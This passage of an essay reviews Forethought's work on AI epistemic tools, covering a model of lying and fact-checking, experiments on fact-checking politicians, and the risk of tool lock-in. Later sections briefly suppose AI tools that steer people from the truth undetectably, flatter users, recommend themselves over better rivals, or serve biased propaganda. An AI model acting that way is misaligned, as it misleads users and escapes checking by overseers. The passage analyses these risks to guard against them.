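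If *p* is 0.3, the expected penalty for a lie is 12 points in the honest society and 4.5 in the dishonest one. The penalty outweighs the gain from lying only in the honest society, so each society stays as it is, even though both are equally good at catching liars. Lying becomes worthwhile in both societies if *p* falls below 0.25, and in neither if *p* rises above 0.67.

A temporary increase in *p* could then have a lasting effect. The dishonest society would need tools that raise *p* from 0.3 to more than 0.67. Once speakers had become honest and *c* had risen to 40, *p* could fall back to 0.3 without the lies returning. Forethought thinks new communication technology creates an opportunity for this kind of change, because it alters factors such as how hard it is to monitor honesty.

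Weaker tools could help a society that is already partly honest. Suppose *c* rises steadily from 15 to 40 as the share of honest speakers grows. Lying then stops being worthwhile once 73% of speakers are honest if *p* is 0.3, or once 20% are if *p* is 0.5.

### When audiences disagree about who lied

Exposure hurts a speaker only if the audience believes it. If the cost is proportional to the share of the audience that does, the thresholds change:

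| Share of the audience that believes the exposure | Honesty survives if *p* is above | Widespread lying ends if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.50 | No value is high enough |

In a country where each half of the public trusts only its own side's fact-checkers, even perfect detection wouldn't end widespread lying. With *p* at 0.3, lying would also start to spread in the honest society if a fifth of the audience stopped believing the exposures.

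Rival raters could do further damage by accusing honest people. Suppose the dishonest society exposes 80% of lies, but a partisan rater also convinces everyone that 20% of honest statements are lies. A speaker now loses an average of 12 points for lying and 3 for being honest. The difference of 9 is less than the 10 points a lie gains, so lying is again the better strategy. A politician could cause this by smearing honest opponents, without defending his own record.

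Some evidence suggests that fact-checkers favour their own side. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) cites a study of France which found that six fact-checkers connected to media organisations were less likely to check people who shared their ideology, and more likely to agree with them.

On the other hand, partisan trust may be less rigid than assumed in the 50% row. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on an experiment with 216 people. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies on abortion, an especially polarising subject, in which fact-checks lowered people's opinion of politicians who had spread misinformation. So *c* is probably above zero even on divisive subjects, although people who think less of a politician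 may still vote for them.

### What politicians do when someone checks them

Two field experiments tested whether politicians themselves behave differently. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied 1,169 legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election. They sent a randomly chosen group three rounds of letters, telling them that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active in their state and that a bad rating could harm their careers. Other legislators got letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy, or no letters.

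PolitiFact or the media questioned the accuracy of only 5 legislators in the warned group (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction, but would narrowly miss the usual standard in a two-sided test. PolitiFact's ratings alone showed no significant difference.

The letters made the legislators more aware of fact-checking but didn't make fact-checking more common. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that politicians might care less about fact-checks if fact-checks were more common. A tracker that rated everyone could have this problem, because a bad rating is less embarrassing when most of a politician's colleagues have one too.

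For ten weeks in 2021, Mattozzi and colleagues tested actual fact-checks on a group of 55 members of parliament, with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation. Each week they randomly chose one member who had made a false statement the week before, and one of that member's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement on the Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also advertised each fact-check online around the parliament building so that the other politicians would know about it.

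The ten politicians who received a fact-check made fewer false statements afterwards. The number fell by more than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), and the drop lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because someone picked after a bad week will tend to have a better one next. When the researchers reran the analysis as if Pagella Politica had checked someone else who had also made a false statement that week, the apparent drop was less than half as large.

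Mattozzi and colleagues found no sign that politicians became more careful when a party colleague or fellow committee member was fact-checked. If checks mainly deter the person checked, a few prominent examples won't change a whole parliament. Fact-checkers would have to cover nearly every politician, which is too much work for human staff but might be possible with the software Forethought describes.

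But the politicians also spoke less, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify. They didn't replace their false statements with true ones. Most political speech is already unverifiable. Across this experiment, a pilot and an observational study, Mattozzi and colleagues collected 62,918 statements, of which 2,257 were verifiable and 448 were false. A tracker that scored only verifiable claims would have left out 96% of the statements.

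Suppose the model also includes vague insinuations, which gain the speaker 4 points and which nobody can prove false. In the dishonest society with *p* at 0.8, a lie loses 2 points on average and an honest statement gains nothing, so speakers would switch from lying to insinuation. Reliability tracking would therefore not be enough without something like rhetoric highlighting, which is harder to do accurately.

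Tools could also reduce how much a politician gains from a lie. In an experiment reported in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022), fact-checks cut the sharing of false statements on Facebook by about 45%, whether people had to see the fact-check or chose to. Community notes seem to reduce reposts by a similar amount. If a politician's gain from a lie shrank in proportion, from 10 points to 5.5, lying would stop being worthwhile in the dishonest society at a *p* of 0.37 instead of 0.67. However, the findings on sharing and reposts don't show that people whose posts receive notes write fewer false ones afterwards.

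### How AI could make beliefs worse

A 0.3 chance of exposure may be hard to maintain if AI makes lying easier and checking harder. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt considered this on 12 April in Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*. The "good" is mostly the tools in the sketches. AI can think quickly and at low cost, and can spread knowledge that tends to stay within specialist communities.

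The "bad" is harm that nobody intends:

- The world may change too fast for people to follow, even with the best AI tools.
- Plausible errors, catchy half-truths and convincing fake recordings may become so common that people can't tell which evidence is real.
- Fear and upheaval may make people think less clearly.
- People may trust a poor tool because it came first, or rely on AI so much that they lose the ability to think critically.
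- Some people may end up in closed bubbles, where AI filters everything they learn.

The "ugly" refers to deliberate misuse of AI. Governments or companies could use AI for tailored propaganda, or give people AI companions with a subtle bias. They could discredit institutions and tools that help people find the truth, or bury an important fact under hundreds of readable reports. They could also monitor private messages and punish people who seem to be thinking the wrong things. Forethought adds that some of these harms could happen without a grand plan, as when a company trains its AI on a signal such as profit and doesn't notice how this affects users' beliefs.

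Whoever controls a few widely used AI systems could influence many people at once. Marchal and colleagues point out that language models already curate much of the information people receive, often in place of a search engine.

Forethought thinks public life could become more honest or less, because both good and bad conditions reinforce themselves, much as Finnveden had argued about methods of inquiry. For example, a cult that cuts its members off from their families removes the people most likely to change the members' minds. AI adds two feedback loops. Developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over, and early AI systems shape what users expect from later ones.

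Two things have limited such spirals in the past. Propagandists need many willing helpers, who may refuse, and people learn to spot new kinds of deception. Forethought argues that AI could weaken both limits by replacing the helpers and changing the environment faster than people adapt. It also suggests that this may speed up a decline more than an improvement. In its example of an improvement, the public uses provenance tracing and rhetoric highlighting by default. Politicians respond with subtler language, as the Italian politicians did, but Forethought expects a large net benefit because a claim's origins are hard to fake.

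That seems plausible for claims with documents behind them. It is less convincing for insinuation, which has no origin to trace.

Forethought leaves open whether it matters more to help everyone or to help the clearest thinkers. It is also unsure how the powerful would fare in a badly misinformed world. Their AI systems might learn from the same misinformation, or the powerful might keep accurate systems for themselves and leave everyone else confused.

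### What readers added

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that most of the practical work is checking, such as tracing evidence and finding the best arguments on each side. On this view, AI helps more by doing clerical work in large amounts than by having new insights.

The same reader thought motivation might be an even larger part of the problem. People who feel threatened may turn to "tribal cognition", saying and believing things mainly to show loyalty. A propagandist can encourage this without convincing anyone of a particular lie, by producing so much noise that people correctly conclude they can't tell what is true and rely on their own side instead. In terms of the model, exposure then does a liar little harm even when the evidence is public, because the audience has stopped looking at it.

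Another reader also worried about unequal access to the best AI, and added that rivals would waste much of their money because each would have to guess how much the others were spending.

On LessWrong, a reader doubted that the "good" was arriving. AI systems already think more cheaply than people and know more than any one person, but this reader still couldn't get a trustworthy opinion from one on whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable. The reader thought AI was speeding up work with quick feedback, such as mathematics, coding and manipulating people, while doing little for philosophy or long-term strategy. Another commenter replied that models are weak at monitoring their own thinking but have been improving, and that researchers have several ways to improve this further.

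### When anyone can build the tools

The complaint about feedback is close to the central point of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden had published on 1 April. Forethought argues that the main obstacle to epistemic tools keeps changing. Around 2024, the models weren't good enough. By 2026, many useful tools were possible but nobody had put in the work to build them. As AI takes over research and programming, that work will take little effort for anyone with enough computing power. It will still be difficult to get people to trust the right tools, and to make tools accurate on questions whose answers are hard to check.

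The difficulties vary with what a tool is for:

| Use | Main difficulty, according to Forethought | Suggested early work |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Few severe ones, because events show who was right | Models trained only on old texts, for testing methods |
| Tracking misinformation | People may come to trust a bad tool | Open tools that outsiders can audit, and early adoption |
| Conceptual research, such as philosophy | A tool may learn to satisfy people instead of clarifying anything | Training methods that there is reason to think will lead to the truth |

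Even forecasting could cause problems if people trusted it enough. If a famous AI forecaster gave a bank a 60% chance of collapse, customers might withdraw their money and cause the collapse, and the forecaster would get a good score for its prediction. Forethought thinks there is plenty of time to prepare for this.

Its greater concern is "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth and nobody can detect it. For example, people might rely on such a tool to decide whether AI systems are conscious. Developers could have one AI judge another's answers, but they would then need a reason to trust the judge.

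Suppose each new judge inherits some of the errors of the judge that trained it and adds errors of its own on 2% of questions. The error rate settles at 4% if each judge inherits half of the previous judge's errors, and at 20% if it inherits nine-tenths. Developers would need an independent check to know which case they were in, and they may not have one for philosophical questions.

A LessWrong reader argued that the only way to be highly confident of avoiding such errors is to solve "metaphilosophy", or understand what philosophy is and how it makes progress. An author replied that he was aiming for something in between, where people take steps that help somewhat and things turn out well partly through luck. The reader worried that leaders of AI companies might read the article and underestimate the remaining danger. The author thought readers would understand that promising steps aren't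 a full solution. He added that solving metaphilosophy might not be enough either, because people might not care about doing philosophy well. He thought slower AI development, including a global pause, would probably help, but even a very long pause wouldn't make the risk very low.

The reader still wanted a sentence or two about the remaining risk. That is fair, because few people outside the field know the problem well enough to add the caveat themselves.

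Another reader worried that an AI that becomes better at working out what is true may also become better at building more powerful AI, because good research consists largely of the same work. The reader doubted that the two abilities would improve equally, and hoped that business customers would push developers to favour accuracy over flattery. Finnveden's earlier distinction between "understanding" and "building" partly answers the worry, but it helps least with tools for research.

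### Whether to build early

Forethought argues against waiting to build, even though waiting might be reasonable if tools will soon be cheap to make. Its main argument is that a trusted tool attracts users, which earns it more trust, so the first tool may be hard to replace. If careful people stayed out for fear of this "trust lock-in", someone else would build the first tool. Some of the work also moves at human speed, such as collecting examples of wise decisions or recording how researchers discuss a problem, so more computing power can't easily make up for a late start.

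Forethought warns that an early, mediocre tool could win people's trust and then lock them in by recommending itself over better rivals. A careful builder's first version might be that tool. Forethought argues that early development doesn't clearly make lock-in more likely, because some tool will come first anyway. But that doesn't address how good the locked-in tool will be, and a tool from 2026 will probably be less accurate than one from 2029.

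Users may not notice that a later tool is more accurate. Suppose the early tool's verdicts are right 85% of the time and a later rival's are right 95% of the time. If someone checks 20 verdicts from each, there is about a one-in-five chance that the better tool will show no advantage. Someone who checked 2,000 from each would expect about 300 errors from the early tool and 100 from the rival, a difference that is easy to see. A public test could therefore reduce lock-in in a way that individual users' own checks can't.

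Lock-in may be worse if users don't want an accurate tool. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, raises the possibility that AI could help people defend false beliefs indefinitely. Test results would not help users much if their AI explained the results away.

The case for building early is therefore strong for forecasting, where a published record would expose a bad early product, but weaker for a service that rules on what counts as misinformation, because its mistakes are harder to prove. Testing looks like the safest early investment, since good tests stay useful whichever tool succeeds. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggested an independent organisation to evaluate AI systems' truthfulness. In the April article, he and Cotton-Barratt suggest that organisations with good incentives but little money could concentrate on evaluating tools,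 which may cost less than building them.

Anyone who launches a misinformation tracker early could publish its verdicts and evidence in a form that rivals can reuse. A better tool could then start from the same record, and users would lose less by switching to it.
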